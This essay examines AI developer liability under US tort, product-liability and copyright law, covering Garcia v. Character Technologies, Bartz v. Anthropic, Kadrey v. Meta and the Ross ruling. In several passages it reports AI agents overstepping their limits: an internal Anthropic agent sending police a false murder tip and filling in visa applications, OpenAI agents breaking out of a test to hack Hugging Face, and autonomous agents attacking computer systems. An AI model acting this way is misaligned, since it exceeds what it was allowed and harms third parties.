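# Developer liability as common ground for creators, unions and catastrophic-risk advocates

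## Liability law and the three groups that want more of it

Developer liability is the legal responsibility of the companies that design, train and release AI models for the harm those models cause. In the United States, most of it comes from tort law, the largely judge-made state law that lets an injured person sue whoever wronged them, usually for money. Judges developed tort law through cases about things like carriages, boilers, cars and medicines, and they are now deciding how much of it applies to chatbots and AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on a computer with little supervision). In 2025 and 2026, three groups with little else in common pressed for AI developers to carry more liability: people whose creative work was used to train the models, unions whose members fear losing work to them, and advocates worried about AI catastrophes.

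### The groups and their grievances

Creators are the writers, artists, musicians, performers and rights holders whose work or likeness AI companies use. For example, a novelist might learn that a developer copied eight of her books into a training set without asking or paying her, a practice known as unlicensed training. She objects to the copying itself, and has no good way to tell whether it reduced her sales.

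A union's typical case is quite different. A claims handler at an insurance company spends her days writing to policyholders. The insurer buys access to a model that writes the letters, then cuts her hours and, a year later, her job. This is displacement without any malfunction, since the model did what its developer advertised. The insurer, which lawyers would call the deployer because it puts the model to use, made the decision, and the developer has never heard of her.

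Catastrophic-risk advocates are organisations and researchers mainly concerned with AI failures or misuse that could kill many people or escape human control. Their example might be a man who depends on an oxygen concentrator at home and ends up in intensive care when an AI agent takes down the regional power grid. He never used the model or agreed to its terms of service. This example is hypothetical, while the other two describe fairly ordinary events, but its elements are realistic. *AI is making critical infrastructure easier to attack* (Sabin, 2026) described AI speeding up a wave of attacks on utilities. Two months later, the same reporter covered research on models' growing skill at such attacks in *AI is getting better at hacking power and water systems* (2026). Agents have also broken into computer systems without human supervision, according to PBS News' *AI agents are hacking systems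 without any input from humans* (2026).

Creators and unions overlap. SAG-AFTRA, which represents film and television performers, and the Writers Guild, which represents screenwriters, are both creator bodies and unions. An actor can object as a creator that a studio made a digital copy of her face, and as a worker that the copy took three days of work from her. A screenwriter whose dialogue ends up in a training set may have much the same grievance as a novelist but no copyright to sue on, because the studio that hires screenwriters usually owns the copyright in the script. The catastrophic-risk advocates are mostly non-profits and academics. They speak for people who might be hurt in a future accident, but a lawsuit for damages requires someone who has already been injured.

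### What a tort claim consists of

A driver looks down at his phone, runs a red light and breaks a cyclist's leg. To win damages, the cyclist must prove four things. First, the driver owed her a duty of care, which is easy to show because drivers owe one to everyone on the road. Second, he breached that duty by looking at his phone. Third, the breach caused her injury. She must show that she would not have been hurt without it, and that her injury is close enough to the kind of danger that made his conduct careless for a court to hold him responsible (lawyers call this second requirement "proximate cause"). Fourth, she suffered damage of a kind the law compensates. If the driver had run the light and hit nobody, the police might have fined him, but no one could have sued him in tort.

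The cyclist's claim is for negligence, which is liability for harm caused by a failure to take reasonable care. What counts as reasonable depends on the circumstances, and juries mostly decide it by common sense. Judge Learned Hand proposed a well-known formula in a 1947 case about a barge that had broken loose. If B is the burden of a precaution, P the probability of the accident it would prevent and L the size of the loss, a person who skips the precaution is negligent when B < P × L. Suppose a $10,000 repair would remove a one-in-a-hundred chance of a $5 million accident. The expected loss is $50,000, so the owner should have paid for the repair. The formula is harder to apply when L is enormous and nobody can estimate P, which is roughly the situation catastrophic-risk advocates describe.

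Product liability applies to makers and sellers when a defective product or an inadequate warning hurts someone. Suppose the handle of an electric kettle snaps and the person pouring is scalded. If this one kettle left the factory with a bad joint, it has a manufacturing defect. If the whole line has handles too thin for a full kettle, it has a design defect. If the handle weakens in a dishwasher and the box did not mention it, the maker failed to warn. For manufacturing defects, most American courts impose strict liability, meaning that the maker pays whether or not it took reasonable care. Design defects are more contested, and many courts require the claimant to show that a reasonable alternative design would have avoided the harm, which brings back much of the reasoning used in negligence cases. That test is even harder to apply to software. McGuireWoods' *Can Social Media or AI Be a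 Defective Product?* (2026), a law firm's newsletter, raises the question of whether a "safer" algorithm is simply a less effective one.

Strict liability also applies to abnormally dangerous activities, and the claimant doesn't need to prove a defect. If a contractor blasting rock for a new road follows every safety rule and the shock still cracks the foundations of a nearby house, the contractor must pay for the damage. The American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and scholars whose "Restatements" of the law many courts follow, defines an activity as abnormally dangerous if it creates a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone involved takes reasonable care, and if it is not in common usage. Driving kills far more people than blasting does, but negligence law covers it instead because nearly everybody drives. Some advocates want courts or legislators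 to classify the most dangerous AI development as abnormally dangerous.

### Copyright claims and regulators' rules

The novelist sues under a different kind of law, the federal copyright statute. She has to prove that she owns the copyright and that the defendant copied protected expression from her book. She does not have to prove carelessness, because copying in good faith can still infringe. Often she need not prove a loss either, because if her work was registered in time she can claim statutory damages, which are sums set by law in place of a measured loss. The infringement itself is the wrong, whereas an accident victim has to trace an injury back to somebody's conduct. The defendant's main answer is fair use, a doctrine that permits some copying without a licence. The rulings about training have largely depended on it.

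In October 2025, Judge Sidney Stein refused to dismiss authors' claims that the text ChatGPT produces infringes their books. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Can't Nix Claims ChatGPT Outputs Infringe Copyrights* (2025) reported the ruling, which concerned the chatbot's outputs rather than the material OpenAI trained it on. Stein compared two outputs about George R.R. Martin's novels with the novels themselves and found enough similarity for the claim to go forward, without considering how careful OpenAI had been.

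Regulation differs from both kinds of lawsuit, mainly in timing and in who controls enforcement. A health inspector can close a kitchen with a broken refrigerator before anyone falls ill. A diner can sue only after getting sick, but she doesn't need an inspector's permission, and she receives the damages, whereas a fine would go to the government. The two systems overlap when a legislature adds a private right of action to a statute, which lets injured people, as well as officials, sue over violations. Courts also sometimes treat the breach of a safety statute as carelessness in itself, called negligence per se.

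Public officials can also sue. On October 14, 2026, the attorneys general of eight states, from Arizona to West Virginia, filed separate but coordinated suits against OpenAI. In *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, Bernard and Hendrix (2026) read the main charge as deception, on the grounds that the company made unfounded claims that its products were safe. The complaints mostly concern harms to individual users, such as encouragement of suicide, dangerous medical advice and the collection of children's data. But the states also raise "rogue" agents that commit computer crimes, and Iowa brings a separate count over OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents. Officials have therefore already brought the catastrophic-risk advocates' worry to court in a small way, without anyone having to lose power first.

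### Whether a chatbot is a product

For someone hurt by a chatbot, much depends on whether the chatbot is a product. If it is, she can use the law of defects and warnings, including its strict-liability parts, which some lawyers consider "highly punitive", as George Mason University's *Interactive AI Chatbot Liability* (2026) puts it. If it is a service, she will generally have to prove negligence. (The question makes little difference to the novelist or the claims handler, since neither is complaining of a defect.)

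The doubt comes from the age of the doctrine. The Restatement that Florida and many other states follow gives examples of products such as a car, a water heater and a chair. Its successor defines a product as tangible personal property sold for use or consumption, and includes other items, such as electricity, when their distribution and use are similar enough. Software does not fit easily into either. UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product* adds further difficulties. Outsiders, and often the makers, cannot see why a model produced a given answer, several companies may have contributed to it, and a system that was safe at launch can change afterwards.

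The second difficulty is that courts have long refused to treat ideas and words as products. They rejected a claim by a mother who blamed a video game for her son's stabbing, and they declined to extend strict liability to the text and pictures of *Dungeons & Dragons*. But in 2022 a Florida trial court held that Lyft's ride-hailing app was a product, in a suit by someone hit by a Lyft driver whom the app had allegedly distracted. That claim did not concern any idea the app expressed. Judges have split over social media along similar lines. One California court found Facebook closer to a service, while the federal judge handling a mass of claims over teenage addiction considered separately whether each of the platforms' features worked like a physical good.

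In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, Megan Garcia sued the company behind Character.AI, an app whose chatbots play fictional people, along with its two founders and Google. Her son, Sewell Setzer III, had taken his own life in February 2024, at age 14, after months of intense conversation with the app's characters. The defendants asked Judge Anne Conway of the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida to dismiss the case, arguing among other things that the app was a service and that its output was protected speech. In May 2025, Conway let most of the claims proceed.

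In deciding whether the app was a product, Conway separated Garcia's objections to what the characters had said to her son, including sexual talk and remarks about suicide, from her objections to the app's design. Garcia complained that the app did not confirm users' ages, gave them no way to report problems or exclude indecent content, and had characters imitate human mannerisms. Conway held that the app was a product so far as the claims arose from design defects, but not so far as they arose from "ideas or expressions within the app". She reasoned that the harmful conversations were possible only because of the alleged design defects.

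The division is workable, but I suspect it is less stable than it looks. In the order, Conway put human mannerisms such as stuttering and sounds like "uhm" under design, yet they reach the user as words on a screen, just as the remarks about suicide did. A video game's script can usually be separated from its software, but a language model's software generates the script, so a good lawyer can describe almost any bad answer as a flaw in either.

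The part of the order about duty has had less attention but may matter more to people outside the chatbot cases. Garcia first argued that the company had a special relationship with her son, like the one a hospital has with a patient in its custody. Conway found no authority for that. She relied instead on a broader Florida rule, under which anyone whose activity creates a "generalized and foreseeable risk of harming others" has a duty to reduce the risk or guard against it, if they can control it. She held that the defendants had created such a risk by releasing the app to the public. The rule does not limit the duty to customers, so the man with the oxygen concentrator could at least try to invoke it. He would still have to prove breach and causation, and another state might define the duty more narrowly.

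OpenAI is disputing liability in another federal case in Florida, over the April 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University. A woman alleges that ChatGPT encouraged the gunman. OpenAI says it could not have known what he planned and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime* reported that, in a later filing opposing three suits over the shooting, the company argued that a chatbot is not liable for the criminal use of factual information and that ChatGPT is not a product.

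First Amendment protection for chatbot output could still override all of these rules. Conway wrote that she was "not prepared to hold that Character A.I.'s output is speech" at that stage. *Suicides, Settlements, and Unresolved Chatbot Issues*, from the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, argues that the First Amendment does protect the output and would probably defeat most tort claims, including negligence. It also notes that causation is hard to prove in suicide cases because suicides have many contributing causes. Defamation claimants, however, need the output to count as somebody's statement. In July 2026 Google failed to get a defamation suit dismissed that the activist Robby Starbuck had brought over false statements by its AI, according to Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026).

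Conway's order does not bind other courts, and it came on a motion to dismiss, where a judge assumes the claimant's allegations are true. No jury tested those allegations, because Character.AI agreed in January 2026 to settle *Garcia* and several similar suits. McGuireWoods considers the larger doctrinal questions mostly open.

The next answers may come from California. In February 2026 a court there coordinated twelve cases against OpenAI in which plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT reinforced delusions and endorsed suicidal thoughts, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). By August the judge had appointed lead lawyers for the plaintiffs, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). In October the advocacy group Tech Justice Law and its co-counsel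 filed four more suits, which they expect to join the rest. Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) reported in April that the judge in a separate federal case, *Lyons v. OpenAI*, had refused OpenAI's request to dismiss the suit or pause it in favour of the state proceedings. Congress could also settle the product question by passing the proposed AI LEAD Act, which would classify AI systems as products.

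## Why all three groups turn to liability

When a developer decides how thoroughly to test a model, it counts the costs it will bear itself, such as testers' pay and sales lost during testing. If the model later takes down a power grid, most of the loss falls on hospitals, shops and households that never did business with the company. The economic argument for liability is that a developer that has to pay for those losses will look for the cheapest way to prevent them. Catastrophic-risk advocates rely heavily on this argument. It fits the grievances of creators and unions less well, and they have other reasons for wanting liability.

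### Precautions and the Hand formula

The barge in Learned Hand's 1947 case, the *Anna C*, sank off Manhattan with a cargo of flour. Two men from a tug had checked her mooring lines and judged them secure, but she broke loose, and a tanker's propeller tore a hole in her hull. Nearby tugs had pumps that could have kept her afloat, but nobody knew she was leaking because her attendant had gone ashore 21 hours before she broke away. Hand (1947), in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co*, held that the owner should have had someone aboard during working hours and therefore had to bear a third of the damage from the sinking. He did not assign figures to the probability, the injury or the burden. He reasoned that a storm or a crowded harbour calls for more care, and he counted the attendant's freedom as part of the burden, since the barge "must not be the bargee's prison".

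The formula compares the cost of a precaution with the expected harm it removes. Suppose a frontier developer is about to release a model that has a 1-in-1,000 chance of causing a $50 billion blackout, which is an expected loss of $50 million. Extra testing and containment would cost $20 million and halve the chance, reducing the expected loss by $25 million. The precaution is worth taking because it costs less than the expected harm it removes. If it cost $30 million, it would fail the test, even though $30 million is less than the total expected loss.

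Whether the developer takes the precaution depends on what it would have to pay after a blackout. Its expected costs under each rule are:

| Rule | Without the precaution | With the precaution |
|---|---|---|
| No liability | $0 | $20 million |
| Negligence | $50 million | $20 million |
| Strict liability | $50 million | $45 million |

With no liability, the developer saves $20 million by skipping the precaution. Under negligence, it pays only for the precaution, because taking reasonable care protects it from liability. Under strict liability, it pays for the precaution and any harm that still happens, which is cheaper than skipping the precaution and paying for twice as much harm. This last comparison holds only if the developer has at least $40 billion to lose. More generally, *Liability for Accidents* (Shavell, 2005) explains that both rules lead to the same precautions if courts set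 the standard of reasonable care correctly.

### How much of the activity to undertake

The choice of rule affects whether the developer releases the model at all. Suppose the release would earn $30 million before any of these costs. Under negligence, the developer spends $20 million on the precaution, owes nothing if the blackout happens anyway, and makes $10 million. Under strict liability, it must also count the remaining $25 million of expected harm as a cost. The release now has an expected loss of $15 million, so a sensible company delays it, narrows it or charges more for it.

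Shavell (1980) made this point with cars in *Strict Liability versus Negligence*. Under a negligence rule, careful motorists aren't liable for accidents, so they have no reason to consider the danger to pedestrians when deciding whether to drive, and will sometimes do so on a whim. If they had to pay for every accident they caused, some of those drives would no longer seem worth it. Taxi companies would raise their fares to cover the injuries that careful driving doesn't prevent, and people would take fewer taxis.

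*The Mistaken Restriction of Strict Liability to Uncommon Activities* (Shavell, 2018) rejects the courts' usual rule that a dangerous activity must also be uncommon to fall under strict liability. That rule could make strict liability harder to apply to AI, since using a model is now very common, even though training a frontier model is not.

Courts also have less to determine under strict liability. To apply the negligence rule properly, a judge or jury has to work out what the developer should have done and what it actually did. Under strict liability, once the claimant has shown who caused the harm, they need only assess the harm itself. Shavell's example of care that a court can't observe is how often a driver checks the rear-view mirror. How closely a company reads its own agents' logs may be a similar case. Kahn (2026), in *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea for forcing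 AI companies*, describes an internal Anthropic agent that tried to fill in US visa applications and sent Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. Anthropic apparently discovered this only months later, while reviewing old logs. A developer that pays for all the harm its agents do has a reason to read the logs promptly, even if a court could never establish how promptly it should have read them.

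The argument is strongest where the victims are strangers to the developer. Shavell pointed out that if diners knew exactly how risky each restaurant was, they would avoid the dirty ones, and restaurants would keep clean even without liability. A large company buying an AI agent can ask for test results and negotiate the contract. The man with the oxygen concentrator can do neither. But potential victims can sometimes protect themselves, and full compensation gives them less reason to. A utility certain of recovering every loss might put off fixing its own security. The usual solution is to reduce or eliminate the defendant's liability when the victim was also careless.

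A more serious difficulty is that nobody knows the probabilities. Strict liability moves the job of estimating them from the court to the developer, which probably knows more but may still be badly wrong. If the company in the example believed that the chance of a blackout was one in a million, it would expect to lose $50,000 and see no point in spending $20 million. Informed people disagree by at least that much about AI. Pringle (2026) reports in *If AI is going to destroy humanity, Scott Bessent says hyperscalers* that Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, put the chance of AI wiping out humanity within a decade at up to 10%. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, said of such fears that "this is becoming a panic" (CBS News, *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*). Two developers with those beliefs would adopt very different levels of caution under the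 same liability rule.

### What each group wants from it

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on catastrophic risk, makes the deterrence argument almost in Shavell's terms. *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), its short case for its model bill, describes strict liability as "a powerful incentive" for developers "to make their models safe before release". The institute compares frontier development to blasting, on the grounds that both remain highly risky even with safeguards. That remaining risk is the $25 million that a careful developer can ignore under negligence. The institute adds a practical argument that "victims can't prove what they can't see" when a few companies hold the evidence about design and training. It also objects to contracts in which developers push responsibility onto smaller businesses that can't test or fix the underlying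 model.

Creators mainly want developers to ask for permission and pay. *America Needs One Rulebook for Artificial Intelligence* (2026), from the office of Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, makes their case for a bill that would let people sue companies for training on their data or copyrighted work without explicit consent. Blackburn had met more than 20 creators, who told her that unauthorised digital copies threatened their livelihoods. She also warned that AI could cut musicians' incomes by a quarter.

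The two complaints need different remedies. A right to refuse would let a songwriter sell a licence or keep her songs out of a training set, but it would not bring back listeners who have switched to machine-made music, because a developer could still produce that music from the songs of people who agreed. Protecting consent also requires larger awards than deterrence does. If a developer risks paying only the ordinary licence fee for copying without permission, it may as well copy first, since many owners will never find out or sue. Creators therefore want awards above the licence fee, or injunctions, which are court orders that stop the use. Shavell describes an injunction as a kind of regulation that a private person initiates.

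Unions can use liability to hold developers accountable and to gain bargaining power. The 2023 strikes by American screenwriters and film actors ended with contracts that limit how studios may use AI, but those contracts don't bind the developers whose models the studios use. If workers could sue developers, a union would have something to trade in negotiations. Developers would also pass some of the expected cost of liability on to their customers, so the insurer that cut its claims handler's hours would pay more for the model and save less by using it.

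The deterrence argument gives this position little support. In his 1980 article, Shavell measures welfare as everyone's benefits minus accident losses and the cost of preventing them, and he expressly leaves out how fairly the result is distributed. When an insurer replaces a claims handler, her lost wages are largely the insurer's savings, so by Shavell's measure the change may even be an improvement. A union can argue from fairness rather than deterrence that it matters a great deal who gains and who loses, and many people would agree.

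Legislators have so far tended to treat displacement as something to monitor. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, want the Energy Department to test advanced models and collect data on "adverse AI incidents". Their definition includes a significant erosion of "healthy labor markets", according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026). The government would then have figures on lost jobs, but the claims handler would still have no grounds to sue.

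### The reasons they share

The groups agree more on why they prefer courts to regulators. *Liability, regulation, and AI's new false dichotomy* (Marcus, 2026) reprints an exchange from a May 2023 Senate hearing in which Hawley made the basic case. He said agencies "usually get captured by the interests that they're supposed to regulate" and asked OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, "Why don't we just let people sue you?" Altman replied that he thought people already could. In The Capitol Forum's *The AI Industry Wants Out of the Law* (2026), the law professor Zephyr Teachout builds on the point about capture, arguing that if state attorneys general and private citizens can all enforce the law, a company that wins over one federal agency still has to deal with the other enforcers.

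All three groups have some reason to worry about this. A novelist or a local union has much less influence in Washington than a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars, but a lawsuit requires only a claimant, a lawyer and a recognised wrong. The novelist can already sue for copyright infringement under federal law, while the claims handler may have no recognised wrong to sue over.

Liability also spares legislators from writing technical rules that the next model might make obsolete. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told a Senate hearing in September 2026 that the common law is "flexible and adaptable enough" to apply old principles to new situations, as Roll Call reported. This matters most to catastrophic-risk advocates, because nobody can yet specify a test that would show a frontier model to be safe. Creators need it less, because a statute could state a simple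 rule like "Ask before you copy" in a sentence. Under negligence, a jury would still have to decide some technical questions, such as whether the $20 million of extra testing was reasonable.

### Lateness and lost innovation

Courts can award damages for a catastrophe only after it happens, but supporters of liability say the threat of damages deters companies beforehand. Teachout describes one way it might. A company that wants to sell shares to the public must disclose serious risks. If investors read that its product could expose it to enormous damages, they will invest elsewhere, and the company, knowing this, won't build the product. She credits lawsuits with making cars safer and forcing drug makers to disclose risks that regulators had missed.

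Those examples may be too encouraging. Cars and medicines injure people one at a time, so manufacturers can learn from the early cases. The first AI catastrophe might be far larger than anything the courts have handled. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of the AI industry, told Hawley in 2023 that litigation could take a decade or more. Kahn also cites an Axios report that senior AI executives and researchers think a major incident is inevitable, and that OpenAI and Anthropic have been privately planning how to handle the backlash. The companies are still building frontier models, so the present threat of lawsuits evidently isn't enough to stop them. Supporters of strict liability could fairly answer that they want to change the law because the present threat is weak and uncertain.

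A tax equal to the expected harm would avoid the delay, because the developer would pay before anything went wrong. But the government could set the tax only if it knew the probability of harm, whereas a court can wait and measure the damage.

Other critics worry that liability would stop useful work. *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI*, in the libertarian magazine Reason, objects that Hawley's liability and testing bills would make companies spend time and money "bubble-wrapping their tools" instead of maintaining America's lead. At the September hearing, Senator Joni Ernst said that the United States must not "fall behind China". Shavell would answer that strict liability stops only projects whose benefits are smaller than their full costs, including harm to others. In the earlier example, a project worth $60 million to the developer would still go ahead despite the $45 million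 bill.

That answer holds only if the developer collects the benefits, which it often doesn't. A company that releases an open-weight model, publishing its parameters for anyone to run, may earn nothing when a hospital uses the model well but could owe billions if a criminal misuses it. Strict liability could therefore suppress open models that do more good than harm. Kahn lists this among strict liability's main drawbacks, along with the possibility that AI companies would move into their customers' businesses, presumably to control how people use the models.

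The point about China is harder to settle, because a foreign developer beyond the reach of American courts could ignore a judgment, so some of the risky work might move abroad. But American companies can't avoid liability everywhere by defeating it at home. Constantin (2026) notes in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* that the European Union applies strict liability to standalone software from December 9, 2026.

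### Liability as a substitute for regulation

In the autumn of 2026, officials who wanted to avoid new rules also supported liability. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called in September for developers to slow down and asked for an antitrust exemption so that rivals could coordinate. Sacks, the White House's AI czar until March, told the companies to slow down on their own if they wished. "Stop pretending you need a regulatory approval process that supersedes product liability," he wrote in a post quoted in Talking Points Memo's *AI Frontier Labs and the Loving Hand of Product Liability*.

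Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent made a similar argument. He told CNBC that the companies were warning of extinction while asking the government to "take the liability off of our hands", and that the government would refuse. When OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, he blamed the company's management. *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he called liability the best way to guarantee safety in testimony to Congress.

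Neither man opposed every rule. Sacks told Bloomberg he would accept transparency and audit standards if the auditors were truly independent, according to a Chinese report of the interview (凤凰网, *白宫科技顾问抨击美AI巨头*, 2026). Bessent said the US would propose an AI incident warning system with China (Stan, *Bessent says AI alarmism without solutions is not leadership*, 2026). In October the White House ordered AI companies to disclose incidents involving rogue agents and repair the damage. Kahn considered this the closest the administration had come to requiring anything of them.

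Marcus agrees that developers should be liable but calls the choice between liability and regulation false because commercial aviation has both. Karen Kornbluh, a former White House technology official, made the same point about cars, drugs and finance, where companies face government standards, verification and incident reporting as well as lawsuits. Teachout shares much of Sacks's suspicion of a special regulator for AI, but she wants new safety laws as well as stronger liability. She notes that AI companies have sought federal preemption of state law, which could remove much of the tort law that Sacks relies on.

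Existing law may also be weaker than Bessent and Sacks suggest. The main federal hacking statute requires proof of intent, which is hard to attribute to an agent acting on its own. Stanciuc reported that Gabriel Weil, who teaches law at the University of Houston, told Bloomberg there might be nobody to hold liable if an agent did something for which a person could be prosecuted. According to *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), product liability may not fill the gap, because most AI claims would allege design or warning defects, where the rule has moved towards negligence. Under a negligence rule, the developer in the earlier example could take the $20 million precaution, release the model and leave everyone else to bear the remaining $25 million of expected harm. Catastrophic-risk advocates want strict liability largely to prevent that, and Ohm urged Congress to adopt it.

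In 2023, Hawley suggested lawsuits as an alternative to an agency. He now wants both a statute making companies liable for reckless design and the Energy Department's testing programme. This puts him at odds with the White House, although both say developers should answer for what they build.

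## Which injuries can be compensated: copied work, lost jobs and catastrophes

A judge will dismiss a claim over a loss that the law does not recognise, however careless the developer was. American law treats the three groups' losses very unevenly. The novelist may collect thousands of dollars for a copied book without proving that she lost any money. The claims handler will probably collect nothing, even with documents for every missing paycheck. The man with the oxygen concentrator has the most familiar kind of injury, but his claim is also less secure than it looks.

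### Copying and fair use

In March 2025, more than 400 actors, writers, directors and musicians told the White House that AI companies could use their work by "simply doing what the law requires: negotiating appropriate licenses", according to The A.V. Club's *Hundreds of entertainers sign open letter calling for AI copyright protection*. Whether the law requires a licence depends on fair use, which can protect a developer even if it copied a whole book deliberately and for profit.

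Courts weigh four factors. The first is the purpose of the copying, especially whether it was "transformative", meaning that it served a new purpose or added something new. The others are the nature of the original work, how much of it the defendant took, and the effect on the work's market or value. There is no formula for combining these, but the first and last usually matter most.

Two judges in the same federal court in San Francisco ruled on whether AI training was fair use within days of each other in June 2025. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, Anthropic had bought and scanned print books but had also downloaded millions of copies from pirate sites. Judge William Alsup held that training on books was fair use but building a pirated library was not, as Techdirt's *Judge Alsup* (2025) reported. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, Judge Vince Chhabria ruled against 13 authors whose books Meta had used to train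 its Llama models. PayAuthors' *Kadrey v. Meta* (2026) explains that he found the use highly transformative, so the authors needed to win decisively on market harm, and they had offered no evidence of it. A year later they asked him for permission to appeal, citing divergent rulings on the question, according to Law360's *Meta AI Order Offers Novel Question For 9th Circ., Authors Say*.

The first appeals court to rule on AI training sided with the copyright owner. Ross Intelligence, a start-up that closed in 2021, had trained a legal search tool using headnotes, the short summaries of points of law that editors at Thomson Reuters's Westlaw service write. On September 29, 2026, the Third Circuit held that this was not fair use. The case concerned only 2,243 of Westlaw's 28 million headnotes. But Ross had advertised itself as an alternative to Westlaw and used the headnotes because they were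 convenient (Brinsa, 2026, *Fair Use Looks Past the Model*). The court called the use "minimally transformative at best", according to TechSpot's *A court just ruled that training an AI on someone else's editorial* (2026). The court treated training as an intermediate step and considered the purpose of the finished product.

Ross's tool returned passages from existing judgments and wrote nothing, so the decision settles little about chatbots. The judges stressed this, but Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* reports that lawyers expect the question of the ruling's reach to come up in other cases almost immediately. The reasoning could help a newspaper whose articles trained a chatbot that answers questions about the news. It would help the novelist less, because it is harder to show that a general-purpose chatbot exists to replace her books. *Third Circuit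 affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026), from Authors Alliance, a writers' group that favours broad fair use, argues that the court misapplied merger, the doctrine that denies copyright when an idea can be expressed in only a few ways.

The next important ruling will probably come from Judge Stein in New York, who is hearing roughly a dozen combined suits against OpenAI and Microsoft. *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that the parties asked him in September 2026 to decide fair use without a trial, and that in November he accepted 56 briefs from outsiders. The federal government sided with the developers in a statement to the court, citing its "strong interest" in a robust and competitive AI industry (United States, 2026). According to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler's summary, *US Government Backs Fair Use for AI Training in OpenAI Copyright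 Litigation*, the government wants courts to separate internal training from public outputs, and not to treat training on copyrighted text as infringement by itself. The government also warned that licensing requirements could leave the market to companies able to absorb the cost. Bessent had said the government would not relieve the companies of liability, but on copyright it was asking a court to do something close to that.

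Courts abroad have split too. In November 2025 a Munich court held OpenAI liable over German song lyrics that its models had memorised, reasoning that storing them in a model's parameters counts as copying. The same month, the High Court in London rejected most of Getty Images' case against Stability AI. It held that an image model is not itself an infringing copy if it does not store the pictures it learned from. Getty had already dropped its claim about training because it could not show that the training took place in Britain. Both were first-instance decisions, open to appeal.

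### What Anthropic paid for

Alsup's ruling on piracy left Anthropic facing a trial on damages, and the company settled for $1.5 billion. The US District Court for the Northern District of California gave final approval in July 2026 (*Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement*, 2026). The settlement covers 482,460 works at about $3,000 each, before costs and legal fees. If all eight of the novelist's books qualified, they would bring her about $24,000, which she might have to share with her publishers.

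The sum makes sense only in light of statutory damages. The law lets a jury choose an award for each work within a wide range, so with 500,000 works the possible totals are enormous:

| Award per work | Total for 500,000 works | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|
| $200 | $100 million | Minimum if the infringer had no reason to know it was infringing |
| $750 | $375 million | Ordinary minimum |
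| $3,000 | $1.5 billion | Roughly what Anthropic paid |
| $30,000 | $15 billion | Maximum without wilful infringement |
| $150,000 | $75 billion | Maximum for wilful infringement |

Anthropic paid $1.5 billion, which was four times the ordinary minimum and 2% of the maximum. Even a 2% chance of the largest verdict would have had the same expected cost. The authors also had reasons to settle, because they could have lost at trial and Anthropic was already asking an appeals court to break up the class action.

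Many writers got nothing because the class included only books that had a standard identification number and were registered with the US Copyright Office within five years of publication. The registration also had to come before Anthropic's download or within three months of publication. The judge overruled objections from people who had not registered their work. Class members gave up their claims over Anthropic's past copying and training, but they can still sue over the text its models produced and over anything the company did on or after August 25, 2025.

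Creators' larger disappointment is that the settlement pays for piracy but not for training. JURIST's *Judge approves record $1.5 billion AI copyright settlement involving Anthropic* (2026) notes that Alsup allowed companies to train on books they had bought legally. A developer that follows his ruling can buy one copy of each of the novelist's books, train on them and owe her nothing more. At $20 a copy, 500,000 books would cost $10 million.

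### Market dilution

Suppose a romance writer sells 10,000 books a year until machine-written romances fill the online shops, and then sells 6,000. None of the new books copies a scene or a sentence from hers. Judge Chhabria suggested in *Kadrey* that a court could still count her lost sales against the developer, because the developer had copied her work to train the model that wrote the competing books. This theory is called market dilution.

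The wording of the statute gives it some support. The fourth factor refers to the effect of "the use" on the market for the work or its value, and does not require that effect to come through a copy. Alsup had taken the opposite view, that authors could no more complain about competing books from a trained model than about those from schoolchildren taught to write well. Chhabria thought the comparison was a poor one because a teacher cannot quickly produce countless finished novels.

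*The Big Amici Party in the OpenAI Copyright Infringement Litigation* (Kang, 2026) cites a count in which at least 44 of 56 amicus briefs took a position on the dilution theory. The Authors Alliance, where Kang works, called dilution "ordinary competition". The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, argued that *Bridgerton*'s author has no right to keep other people's romances off the market. The Justice Department also rejects the theory. Sag, a law professor who filed on the fair-use side, stresses that Judge Chhabria's discussion of dilution was not part of his holding.

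Causation seems to be the hardest problem. If the developer had left out the romance writer's books, its model would have written much the same romances. The same is true of almost every other writer, even though the model could not have existed if all of their books had been left out. In *Brief of Amicus Curiae Professor Matthew Sag*, Sag (2026) argues that individual rights are a poor fit for such collective harms. The writers may still have lost something, but if he is right, a shared fund, or licensing through a collecting society like those that pay songwriters for radio play, might suit the injury better than separate lawsuits.

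Creators' simpler theory of market harm is that the developer should have paid for a licence. Chhabria rejected it as circular, because an owner loses a fee only if the law entitles her to charge one. The Copyright Alliance (2026), which represents rights holders, answers in its brief that a robust market already exists, citing deals between AI companies and news organisations, record labels and picture agencies. Sag replies that some of those deals were made to gain access or avoid a lawsuit, and that nobody could license content on the scale of the internet. The growing number of deals makes the circularity objection less convincing than it was in 2023, although a novelist with no lawyer is less able to negotiate one than Universal Music.

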